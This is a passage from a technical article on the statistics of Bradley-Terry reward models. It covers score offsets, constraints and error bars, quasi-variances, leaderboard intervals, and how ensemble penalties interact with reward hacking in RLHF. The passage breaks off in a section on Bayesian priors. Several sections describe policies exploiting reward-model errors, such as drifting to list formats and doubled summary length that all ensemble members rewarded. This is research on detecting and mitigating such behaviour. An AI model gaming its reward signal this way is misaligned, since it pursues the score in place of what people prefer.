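At this threshold, the expected gain from one more answer equals its cost. Adding an offset to the prompt's scores shifts τ by the same amount, so the decision to stop doesn't change. The reward distribution for a new prompt is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate the threshold while it samples. Kalayci and colleagues put scores for different prompts on a common scale by using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare each score with the 99th percentile for the same prompt. On two data sets, their method matched ordinary best-of-n sampling with 15–35% fewer answers on average.

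*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) replaces each answer's score with the probability that a new answer from the same language model would score lower. That probability depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, so the offset doesn't affect it.

Both methods compare an answer with what one language model usually writes for that prompt. If the prompt is too hard for the model, an answer at the 99th percentile may still be wrong. A developer can use these methods to decide when to stop sampling, but not to decide whether an answer is good enough to publish or safe enough to show to a user.

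### How much scores vary between prompts in released models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured what share of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the validation part of HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness, the share was 45–64% for three reward models trained on preferences and about zero for the human ratings.

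The undetermined offset may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. Three other reward models were trained on ratings of single answers, which does penalize a wrong offset, and their shares were still 34–57%. Prompt length may also contribute. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts at the median length, all 17 models they checked scored answers to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings did not clearly differ between the two halves.

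Thresholds also transferred poorly between data sets. For five of six models, a threshold that accepted 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer also accepted 26–35% of those in the other half, but 46–60% of those in HelpSteer2. The answers in the two sets come from different sources, so part of this increase may be due to better answers in HelpSteer2.

### Do the learned offsets carry information?

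Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's average score made selection across prompts worse, although it should help if the variation between prompts is pure noise. They used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each, where differences between prompts account for 26% of the variation in human ratings. Selecting the top 30% of answers by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33. The largest drop, for a model trained on preferences, erased about three quarters of that model's gain over random selection.

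A prompt's average score combines the offset with the real quality of its answers, so subtracting it removes both. Even so, it is surprising that raw scores did so well, because comparisons within prompts don't determine the level of the scores. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) likewise notes that a prompt's expected score need not be learnable even in principle, but finds that a simple linear model can predict it from the prompt alone. The paper attributes this to developers building reward models by fine-tuning pretrained language models. Features that help predict which answer wins may also vary between prompts in ways that track quality. The Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this, so a developer has to check it for each model and data set.

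A reward model's accuracy within prompts poorly predicts how well it selects answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and some to predict the human ratings. The two kinds were about equally good at choosing the best of four answers to a HelpSteer prompt, and the difference of 0.016 rating points could easily be chance. But when selecting the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the models trained on ratings chose answers rated 0.18 points higher than the Bradley-Terry models did.

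Another experiment isolated the effect of each prompt's average rating by training three versions of a model on HelpSteer with the same loss for differences within a prompt. One version also learned the correct averages, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned no averages. Each version's top 30% of answers had an average rating of 3.35 with correct averages, and 3.23 with either shuffled averages or none. The version trained without averages ranked answers within prompts most accurately, at 76.1% compared with 75.3% for the version with correct averages.

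Better data selection has not yet produced a better chatbot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some language models on data selected by raw scores and others on data selected by centred scores, and found no difference between the two kinds of model. Neither kind clearly beat the model it started from (win rates were 50–51%), so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

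## Why does the error bar on a score depend on a convention?

Statistical software routinely prints a standard error beside each Bradley-Terry score, but to do so it must first impose a constraint that fixes the offset. The choice of constraint can turn a narrow error bar into a wide one. One can calculate this effect exactly for a short list of items that people compare many times, without the complications of a neural network.

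### One data set, three sets of error bars

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) names two common constraints: a reference constraint, which sets the score of one chosen item to zero, and a sum constraint, which makes all the scores add up to zero.

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. Four people compare A with B and split evenly, so the estimated margin is 0. About 425 people compare B with C and 62% prefer B, which gives an estimated margin of 0.5. If a share q of n people prefer one answer, the variance of the estimated margin is roughly 1/(nq(1 − q)), which is 1 for A − B and 0.01 for B − C. The formula is crude for only four judgements, but it is good enough for this example. Nobody compares A with C, so the errors in the two margins are independent.

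| Constraint | Variance of A | Variance of B | Variance of C | Total | Variance of B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| A + B + C = 0 | 0.446 | 0.112 | 0.116 | 0.673 | 0.01 |

If A is fixed at zero, B's score is the negative of the first margin, A − B, so its variance is 1. C's score also includes the error in the second margin, B − C, so its variance is 1.01. If the scores must sum to zero instead, A's score is (2(A − B) + (B − C))/3, and its variance is (4 × 1 + 0.01)/9, or 0.446.

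The variance of B − C is the same in every row because the errors in B and C are correlated. With A fixed, both scores contain the whole error in A − B, so their covariance is 1, and the variance of B − C is 1 + 1.01 − 2 × 1 = 0.01. A list of scores and standard errors omits the covariance. Someone who treats the errors as independent would add the variances and get 2.01, which makes the standard error of B − C 1.42 instead of 0.1.

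Plots of the scores can mislead in the same way. With A fixed, the 95% intervals are 0 ± 1.96 for B and −0.5 ± 1.97 for C. They overlap almost completely, although B's lead over C is five standard errors. With B fixed, B's interval has no width and C's runs from −0.7 to −0.3, so they don't overlap.

### What the error bar measures

A constraint turns each score into a difference from a benchmark. If A's score is fixed at zero, B's score is the margin between B and A. If the scores must sum to zero, B's score is the difference between B and the average of all three answers. Both differences are identified, and each error bar is correct for its difference. The error bars seem contradictory only if both are read as the uncertainty about how good B is.

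Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, work out the variances for any constraint of the form Σ α_i r_i = 0, where r_i is the score of item i. Dividing the α_i by their sum gives weights w_i that add up to one. The benchmark is the average score with these weights, and the matrix of variances and covariances is

V = (E − 1w^T) I⁺ (E − w1^T),

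where E is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and I⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information. The pseudoinverse inverts a matrix in the directions where the curvature is positive and returns zero in the flat direction. Under the sum constraint, V is simply I⁺. That zero doesn't mean that anyone has measured the average score. The constraint sets the average to zero by definition, so it can have no error.

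The formula works only if the α_i have a non-zero sum. In a constraint such as A − B = 0, they sum to zero, so the offset stays free. The constraint also forces A and B to tie, whatever the judgements were.

The phrase "sum constraint" is ambiguous. Bradley and Terry made the strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, add up to one. Wu and colleagues point out that this differs from making the scores add up to zero. When the strengths add up to one, the benchmark for small errors is a weighted average of the scores in which stronger items count for more, so the error bars differ again.

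The calculation also needs finite estimates, and for this Wu and colleagues use a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. This is stricter than requiring the graph of comparisons to be connected. Typical reward-model data fail the condition, because an answer that appears in only one comparison has either no wins or no losses. The classical formulas therefore apply to leaderboards and to repeated judgements of the same answers, but not directly to a data set with one judgement per pair.

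### Does the smallest total variance make a convention right?

Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint, and they strongly recommend using it. Changing to another constraint raises the total by n times the variance that the new benchmark has under the sum constraint, where n is the number of items. In the example, fixing A adds 3 × 0.446 to 0.673, which gives 2.01. (The printed proof leaves out the factor n, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

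One illustration comes from a survey at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2020, in which 52 members of the statistics department voted on their favourite online activities during the pandemic. They made 750 comparisons among 21 activities, so each activity appeared in about 71 comparisons on average. By default, the R package BradleyTerry2 uses the first item in the data as the reference. Here that was "Virtual Meeting", which appeared in only 8 comparisons.

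With eight comparisons, the standard error of an activity's score relative to the others can't be below about 0.71. Fixing "Virtual Meeting" at zero added this uncertainty to the scores of the other 20 activities, so their intervals of two standard errors extended at least 1.4 in each direction. Wu and colleagues remark that a plot of such intervals makes it difficult to say that people prefer one activity to another. Under the sum constraint, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and the others were fairly narrow. The margins and their standard errors were the same in both analyses.

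This is a good reason to avoid the package's default. The order of rows in a file shouldn't determine how uncertain the results look. The sum constraint treats all items alike, and it tends to give the widest intervals to the items with the fewest comparisons, as most readers would expect.

Each constraint defines a different quantity, so the smaller variances under the sum constraint aren't the true uncertainty of the scores. A small variance is a reason to prefer one estimator to another when both estimate the same quantity. The theorem shows only that the scores can be estimated more precisely relative to their average than relative to any other benchmark. Someone who wants to know how much better each activity is than a virtual meeting needs the wide intervals. A developer comparing candidate models with the one already in use has a similar reason to choose a reference constraint.

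The theorem also depends on counting every item's variance equally. If only B and C matter, the constraint B + C = 0 is better because it reduces each of their variances to 0.0025. Adding these as if the errors were independent gives 0.005, which is half the true variance of B − C. Error bars on single scores can therefore make a margin look more certain than it is, as well as less certain.

The sum constraint also depends on which items are on the list. Suppose a developer adds a fourth answer, D, and the comparisons determine only its margin from C, with a variance of 4. The variances of B and C then rise from 0.112 and 0.116 to 0.315 each, although the variance of B − C is still 0.01 and there is no new reason to doubt B or C. The variances rise because scores are measured against the average, which now includes an answer about which little is known.

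### Error bars designed for differences

The full covariance matrix would solve the problem, but it is too large to print for a long list. Quasi-variances are a compact substitute. Firth (2000), in *QV Calculator*, describes software that computes one number q_i for each item, chosen so that

variance of (r_i − r_j) ≈ q_i + q_j

for every pair. A reader can then treat the errors as independent and get roughly the right answer for any margin. Firth credits the idea to Ridout and, independently, to Easton, Peto and Babiker, who called it "floating absolute risk". Gayle and Lambert (2006) present it to sociologists as a solution to the "reference category" problem.

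Firth's software finds the quasi-variances by minimizing

Σ [log v_ij − log(q_i + q_j)]²

over all pairs, where v_ij is the variance of the difference between items i and j. The logarithms make the criterion depend on relative errors. Without them, the fit could sacrifice accuracy on a variance of 0.01 for a small improvement on a variance of 1. Since the input consists only of variances of differences, the constraint used to fit the model has no effect on the result.

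One of Firth's examples compares damage rates for five types of cargo ship. With type 1 as the reference, the standard errors for types 2 and 5 are 0.231 and 0.307. Combining them as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.384 for the difference, but the true figure is 0.258. The square roots of the quasi-variances are 0.113 and 0.232, which combine to give 0.258. The quasi-variance approximation is within 1% for all ten pairs of ship types. For the period in which a ship was built, another variable in the same data, the error is up to 6.5% for simple differences and 9.5% for more complicated comparisons.

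With three items the method is exact, because three quasi-variances can match three variances of differences. For A, B and C, the equations are q_A + q_B = 1, q_B + q_C = 0.01 and q_A + q_C = 1.01, which give q_A = 1, q_B = 0 and q_C = 0.01. These equal the variances with B fixed, because the errors in A − B and B − C are independent. They add up to 1.01, compared with 0.673 under the sum constraint. The sum constraint therefore gives the smallest total variance, but it doesn't give the right uncertainty for a difference when a reader combines two error bars. For example, adding its variances for B and C gives 0.228, about 23 times the true variance of B − C.

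With four or more items, quasi-variances are usually approximate. *Quasi-variances* (Firth and Menezes, 2004) identifies conditions under which they are exact, gives bounds on the error and reports high accuracy in a variety of settings.

A quasi-variance is meaningful only when combined with another one, so B's quasi-variance of 0 doesn't mean that anyone knows how good B is. Quasi-variances can be used to decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better, but not to estimate how far an answer's score might be from a fixed threshold.

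Two items don't have unique quasi-variances. There is only one difference between them, so any two numbers that add up to its variance are equally good. Firth calls the choice arbitrary, and his software reports an error instead of choosing. Most answers in reward-model data appear in a single pair, so they have no well-defined quasi-variance.

### How a chatbot leaderboard computes its intervals

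Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a leaderboard that ranks whole language models with the Bradley-Terry formula. It normally multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings, and describes this as "purely cosmetic". Multiplying by 400 changes the unit and adding 1000 shifts every score equally, but some constraint must already have fixed the zero point of the fitted scores. The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, doesn't state which constraint it uses.

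The leaderboard used to compute its intervals by bootstrapping. As Clayton explains in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, the code resampled the votes 100 times, fitted the scores to each sample, and used the median as the rating and the quantiles as the error bar. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard switched in July 2025 to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with much less computing. It also began to give less weight to frequent pairings, so that models with few votes are fairly represented. This reweighting widened the intervals. The changelog lists no later change to the interval method, although in May 2026 the leaderboard added terms to the fit to correct for two biases, one in favour of the model on the left.

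Both methods still need a convention. Each bootstrap fit has to set the offset, and the spread of a model's score across the fits depends on how it does so. The published variances suggest that Arena avoids the problem in the activities survey. In the example output for *Arena-Rank*, the variances of the top ten models range from 9.2 to 65.7. If the reference were a model with very few votes, all ten would be large.

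A more practical difficulty is that Arena uses each model's own interval to decide which models are tied. It gives each model a "rank spread", which runs from its best rank to its worst. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit. Two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which always happens if their intervals overlap. It can also happen when their intervals don't overlap, if a third model's interval overlaps both.

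This rule produces more ties than a test of the difference would. In the *Arena-Rank* example, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1097.9 with an interval from 1082.0 to 1113.8, and OpenAI's o3 has 1079.4 with an interval from 1072.9 to 1085.9. The intervals overlap, so the rule ties the two models. But if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the summed variances, 65.7 + 11.1, or 8.8. The 95% interval for Gemini's 18.5-point lead then runs from 1.3 to 35.7 and excludes zero. Correlated errors would change this result, but the published table doesn't include the covariances.

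Treating errors as independent is safer on a long leaderboard than on a short one. If n models are equally good and every pair plays equally often, the variance of each score under the sum constraint is 1 − 1/n times its quasi-variance, so with 100 models the error bars are almost exactly right for differences between scores. Real leaderboards are less balanced, but Arena's policy statement, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, which limits how uncertain any one score can be.

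With only two answers, the choice of convention matters far more. If 73 of 100 people prefer the first answer, the margin is 1 with a standard error of 0.23. The sum constraint gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard error of 0.11. Treating these errors as independent gives a standard error of only 0.16 for the margin. Fixing the second answer's score at zero gives 1 ± 0.23 for the first and 0 ± 0 for the second, while fixing the first at zero moves all the uncertainty to the second.

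## What does disagreement within an ensemble of pointwise models measure?

When scores are unconstrained, each pointwise model in an ensemble has its own undetermined offset, so the spread of the scores for an answer mixes disagreement about the answer with differences between offsets. Xu and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that a high variance could reflect real uncertainty or only that the members converged to different but equivalent solutions. The objection applies to single scores but not to margins, which can be computed from the same ensemble.

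### Splitting each score into an offset and a remainder

Take a prompt x and a fixed set of answers to it. Let s_k(x) be member k's average score over the set, and let u_k(x, y) be the rest of its score for answer y:

r_k(x, y) = s_k(x) + u_k(x, y).

The variance of the score across the members is then

Var r(x, y) = Var s(x) + Var u(x, y) + 2 Cov(s(x), u(x, y)).

In a margin, each member's offset cancels before anyone compares the members, so

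Var[r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)] = Var[u(x, y1) − u(x, y2)].

A different set of answers would change the split but not the margins. Comparisons within prompts don't limit Var s(x), and adding more of them won't necessarily reduce it. Var s(x) is therefore neither epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense nor aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose three members score two answers as follows.

| | First answer | Second answer | Margin |
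|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Every member predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the first answer, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about the preference, even though each answer's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 across members.

The error grows when bounds on the preference are calculated from bounds on the scores. *RewardUQ* gives each score an interval centered on the members' mean, with a width proportional to their standard deviation. The highest plausible margin is the top of the first answer's interval minus the bottom of the second's, and the lowest is the bottom of the first minus the top of the second. With intervals of one standard deviation on each side, the margin in the example runs from 1 − 5 to 1 + 5, and the preference probability from 0.02 to 0.998. *RewardUQ*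 counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. The intervals in the example overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident even though the members are unanimous. A developer who used such intervals to choose which pairs to label would pay annotators to judge a pair on which the members already agree.

### Why the members' offsets differ

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The seed determined the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training data, and changing these can be enough to produce different offsets.

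The reason is easiest to see if training adjusts only the last layer, so that the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. A feature that describes only the prompt, such as its topic, cancels out of every margin, so its weight keeps its random initial value. So does the constant that many networks add in the last layer. Because these initial values differ between members, they add a different amount to each member's scores for that prompt. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which also changed the features, so this argument is only approximate for their models.

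### Penalties lose their sensitivity

Ensembles became popular in RLHF as a defence against reward hacking, with rules that lower the reward when the members disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested subtracting the members' standard deviation from their mean score. Coste and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the variance instead.

Suppose the members' offsets for a prompt have a standard deviation of 3 and are independent of the remainders. The members agree about answer A apart from the offset, while their remainders for answer B have a standard deviation of 1. A standard-deviation penalty should be 0 for A and 1 for B, but the offsets make it 3 for A and √(9 + 1), or 3.16, for B. The extra penalty for B falls from 1 to 0.16, so it does little to steer the policy away from the uncertain answer.

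A variance penalty is 9 for A and 10 for B, which keeps the gap of 1. The 9 applies to every answer to the prompt, so it cancels from the advantages. This works only if the covariance between offset and remainder is zero, which it rarely is in a small ensemble, even when the two are unrelated in principle. With five members and normally distributed values, the gap between the two variance penalties averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 3, and B receives a smaller penalty than A by chance about 38% of the time. The standard-deviation penalty reverses the order equally often, because the square root doesn't change which variance is larger.

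### The offset can choose the winner

Coste and colleagues also tested worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score any member gives. They reason that the policy can't exploit an error as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. But for models trained on comparisons, "overestimate" has no fixed meaning, because the comparisons don't determine each member's offset.

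Suppose three members score two answers (1, 0), (3, 2) and (−3, −2). Two members favour the first answer by 1, and the third favours the second by 1. If the ensemble ranks answers by their lowest score, the second answer wins, with −2 against −3. Adding 10 to both of the third member's scores raises them to 7 and 8. This changes no member's preference, but the lowest scores are now 1 and 0, so the first answer wins. When the offsets differ by much more than the margins, the minimum always comes from the member with the lowest offset. The ensemble then behaves like that single member, which has the lowest offset only by an accident of training.

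Changing the members' offsets can also change which answer has the higher median. With the original scores, the first answer has the higher median, 1 against 0. Adding 4.5 instead of 10 to the third member's scores makes them 1.5 and 2.5, and the second answer then has the higher median, 2 against 1.5. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum "meaningless" if the members have different offsets. The mean avoids this problem because the average of the members' offsets is itself an offset, which cancels from every margin.

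*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several of these rules from a single formula. It treats the reward as a random quantity and imagines an adversary who can change its distribution to make the expected reward lower. The adversary pays a cost of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution. The resulting reward is

r̃(x, y) = −β log E[exp(−r(x, y)/β)],

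where the expectation for an ensemble is an average over its members. As β grows, the adversary can change less and r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks, r̃ approaches the minimum. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a particular coefficient.

The formula inherits the problem with offsets. Substituting s_k + u_k for each member's score gives

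r̃(x, y) = −β log[(1/K) Σ exp(−s_k(x)/β) exp(−u_k(x, y)/β)].

The factor exp(−s_k/β) weights member k, so a member with a low offset counts for more. With β = 1, the dissenting member in the example has 95% of the weight before the shift and less than 0.1% after it. If the ensemble were infinitely large and its offsets were independent of the remainders, the expectation would split into two factors and the offset would cancel from every margin, but this cancellation isn't guaranteed with three or five members.

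The table gives the first answer's combined score minus the second's under four rules. In the last column, each member's two scores are first shifted to average zero. The variance divides by the number of members, as in Coste and colleagues, and β is 1.

| Rule | Original scores | 10 added to third member | Centred on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.44 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
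| Log-expectation | −0.88 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The shift reverses the choice under all three cautious rules, including the variance penalty, because the third member differs from the others in both its offset and its preference. A larger β makes a reversal less likely, but the shift still changes the margin. At β = 10, the log-expectation rule favours the first answer by 0.15 with the original scores and by 0.57 after the shift.

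*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* warns that the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. It attributes poor calibration to training labels that record only which answer won, even when the annotator had almost no preference. Recording the strength of each preference would help, but the labels would still be comparisons, so they would leave the offset undetermined. The paper also notes that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%, so the spread would be a rough measure even without offsets.

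### Measuring the spread of margins

The simplest fix is to subtract scores within each member before comparing members. Each member's margin is the difference between its scores for two answers, and the standard deviation of these margins across members is the ensemble's uncertainty about the difference. This requires no extra model runs, because the scores already exist. In the example with unanimous members, the result is 0, as it should be. For training with RLOO, a developer can compute each answer's advantage separately for each member and then measure how much it varies across members. Each member's offset cancels when the advantage is computed, so it can't affect this spread.

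Margins can't show which of two answers is uncertain. If each member's two scores average zero, they are half the margin and minus half the margin. The two scores then have equal variance across the ensemble, so a variance penalty subtracts the same amount from both answers. This is why the penalty has no effect in the last column of the table.

Larger groups do not always solve this problem. Suppose a prompt has four answers. Every member gives the same margins among three of them, but the margin between the fourth and any of the others has a variance of 1 across members. After each member's scores are centred on the group average, the fourth answer's score has a variance of 0.56 and the others have 0.06 each. A penalty based on these variances would fall mainly on the fourth answer, which is right if it is a strange answer among three ordinary ones. But the variances would be the same if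 the fourth answer were ordinary and the other three shared a strange feature, and the penalty would then fall mainly on the ordinary answer.

This matters for reward hacking, because a policy that has found an error in the reward model will use it in more and more of its answers. A developer could instead measure margins from a fixed reference, such as an answer the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. If the members disagree about the strange feature, these margins will vary widely between members for every answer that has it and for no others. The penalty can change the policy's behaviour only while some of the sampled answers lack the feature, because a penalty common to all of them cancels out of the advantages. The reference should be an ordinary answer, because uncertainty about it enters every margin.

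### Centring during training

The other repair is to give all the members the same convention for the offset. Eisenstein and colleagues do this with an extra term in the training loss for each pair:

η (r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))²,

where η is a small positive number. The term is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite. A member that scores a pair (3, 2) pays 25η, but it can reduce this to zero by moving to (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the margin at 1. If all three members in the unanimous example did this, their scores would be identical and the standard deviations would fall from 2.5 to 0. (The printed formula adds the term to a likelihood that training maximises, so its sign should be negative there.)

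*RewardUQ* applies the same penalty to each member of its ensembles. It explains that the Bradley-Terry loss ignores additive constants, which could otherwise cause "unintended large standard deviations" and poor calibration, and it describes centring as crucial and often overlooked. In one of its ensembles, small networks share the features of a single language model, and another penalty keeps each network close to its own random starting weights. This second penalty is meant to stop the members from becoming too similar, but it probably also preserves differences between their offsets, which makes centring more necessary.

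Centring also makes the bounds in *RewardUQ* more sensible. If three members give a pair margins of 1, 2 and 3, their centred scores are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the first answer and -0.5, -1 and -1.5 for the second. Each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two standard deviations add up to 1, the standard deviation of the margins. Without centring, the sum is at least the standard deviation of the margins and can be far larger.

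The penalty has a side effect when annotators rank more than two answers to a prompt. For n answers, adding it up over all pairs gives

η [(Σ r_i)² + (n − 2) Σ r_i²].

With two answers, the second term vanishes and the first affects only the offset. With three or more, the second term also pulls every score towards zero, which shrinks the margins. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 average zero but still incur a penalty of 2η. The shrinking of margins is one reason to keep η small.

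Normalising each member's scores over a whole data set is a weaker remedy, because it subtracts one constant per member, while a member's offset can differ for every prompt. If one member's scores are 2 too high on poems and 2 too low on tax questions, their average may be right overall and the scores may still distort the ensemble's spread on both kinds of prompt.

### What happens on a new prompt

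The centring penalty applies only to the training pairs. A network trained with it may also keep its scores near zero on similar prompts, but the loss does not guarantee this outside the training data. All three members in the unanimous example could have zero penalty on the training pairs and still score two answers to an unfamiliar prompt (1, 0), (3, 2) and (−2, −3).

Differences between offsets might then carry some information. Every member was trained to give each training pair an average score of zero, so a wide spread of averages suggests that the prompt is unlike those in the training data. But the margins on that prompt may still be correct. The spread also applies equally to all the answers, so it can't help choose between them. Its size depends on η and the random starting weights, which are unrelated to what people prefer.

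A developer can avoid relying on this generalisation by centring again when using the ensemble. To do this, the developer samples several answers to the new prompt and subtracts each member's average score for them before combining the scores. The result doesn't depend on the members' offsets, but as with any group average, a feature common to most of the answers can look normal.

*RewardUQ* also includes an ensemble with a convention that extends to new prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score of an answer is a constant c times log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Dropping that term leaves scores that satisfy

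Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/c) = 1

for every prompt, because the probabilities π(y|x) add up to one. *RewardUQ* creates the members by randomly switching off parts of one network, and each resulting version obeys the same constraint. No member can add a free constant to its scores. The spread still depends on the convention, however.

### Did offsets distort the published results?

Coste and colleagues don't describe centring or normalising the members' scores, though their code could include such a step. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs. They looked for overoptimisation, in which the score from the small models keeps rising while the score from the large one falls. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty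 caused no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when labels had been flipped. With PPO, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty.

These results suggest that offsets didn't dominate the ensembles. If they had, the worst-case rule would have followed a single member on each prompt and done no better than one reward model. But with flipped labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, its best-of-n answers beat those chosen by single members 58.3% of the time. The mean, whose choices offsets can't affect, did almost as well, at 57.8%, so most of the gain there came from averaging rather than caution. Caution mattered more with PPO and the smallest reward models, where the mean won 50.8% of the time, the worst-case rule 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%.

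The variance also behaved partly like real uncertainty. It started much higher when some labels were flipped. During PPO training on the mean score, it grew by a factor of 2.5 with flipped labels and almost 3 without them. An offset depends only on the prompt, so it can't grow when the policy changes its answers. The increase must come from the part of the scores that depends on the answer. When Coste and colleagues penalised the variance, it grew by only about 20% with flipped labels. These results don't show how much of the variance at the start of training came from offsets. Measuring that would require each member's scores for several answers to the same prompt.

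Eisenstein and colleagues did centre the scores, and they found little difference between the rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it in best-of-n sampling, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on a summarisation task. Caution may add little once the offsets are controlled, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and different language models.

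Among later papers, *RewardUQ* centres its ensembles, while the formulas in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* combine scores without centring them. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the variance of each answer's scores as the usual measure of uncertainty in earlier ensemble methods, and does not mention offsets. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member its own linear layer on top of a shared network and takes the minimum score, which it describes as better suited to epistemic uncertainty than the mean or a lower confidence bound. Centring matters more for this design than for most, because separate linear layers can easily acquire different offsets and large offsets distort the minimum more than they distort the other rules.

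### Disagreement that offsets can't explain, and errors without disagreement

Some evidence of real disagreement comes from measurements that offsets can't affect. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues started with five language models that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best more than half the time.

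During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each prompt and measured how similarly pairs of models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. The offset doesn't affect rankings within a prompt, so the models disagreed about which summaries were better.

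This disagreement was also useful for choosing between summaries. Summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different initial training runs raised it to 90%.

However, the members can agree and still be wrong. After a policy was trained on an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members rewarded these changes, so the problem didn't show up as disagreement in either their scores or their margins. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, to outputs where every member extrapolated in the same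 mistaken way. Centring removes one source of misleading disagreement from an ensemble, but it can't reveal an error that all the members share.

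## Does a Bayesian prior make the uncertainty of a score well defined?

Bayesian statistics offers another way to estimate uncertainty and a serious objection to the claim that comparisons leave a single score without a meaningful error bar. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the scores before anyone has judged an answer. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of the judgements, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, the distribution over the scores after the judgements. If the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one, the posterior is proper too, even if the data don't fully determine the scores. Every score then has a mean and a variance without any added constraint.

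Xu and colleagues anticipate this proposal and argue that a prior on a pointwise model is "difficult to assign", because even unlimited data would not settle which of the equivalent models is right. But a normal prior is easy to write down, so the difficulty can't be technical. Working out what the posterior contains shows where the difficulty lies.

### The part of the prior that never changes

Suppose a prompt has n answers, and the prior gives their scores independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance t². Write each score as r_i = m + u_i, where m is the average of the n scores and u_i is the deviation from it. Under this prior, m is independent of the deviations. The judgements depend only on margins, and r_i − r_j = u_i − u_j, so the posterior splits into two factors:

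p(m, u | data) ∝ p(m) × [p(u) p(data | u)].

The first factor doesn't involve the data. The posterior distribution of the average is therefore the prior distribution, with variance t²/n, and

Var(r_i | data) = t²/n + Var(u_i | data) ≥ t²/n.

This result is exact for any number of comparisons. With two answers, the variance of the margin goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, but half of each score's prior variance remains. The table shows this for t = 1 when 73% of judges prefer the first answer.

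| Judgements | Standard deviation of the margin | Standard deviation of each score | Correlation between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 |
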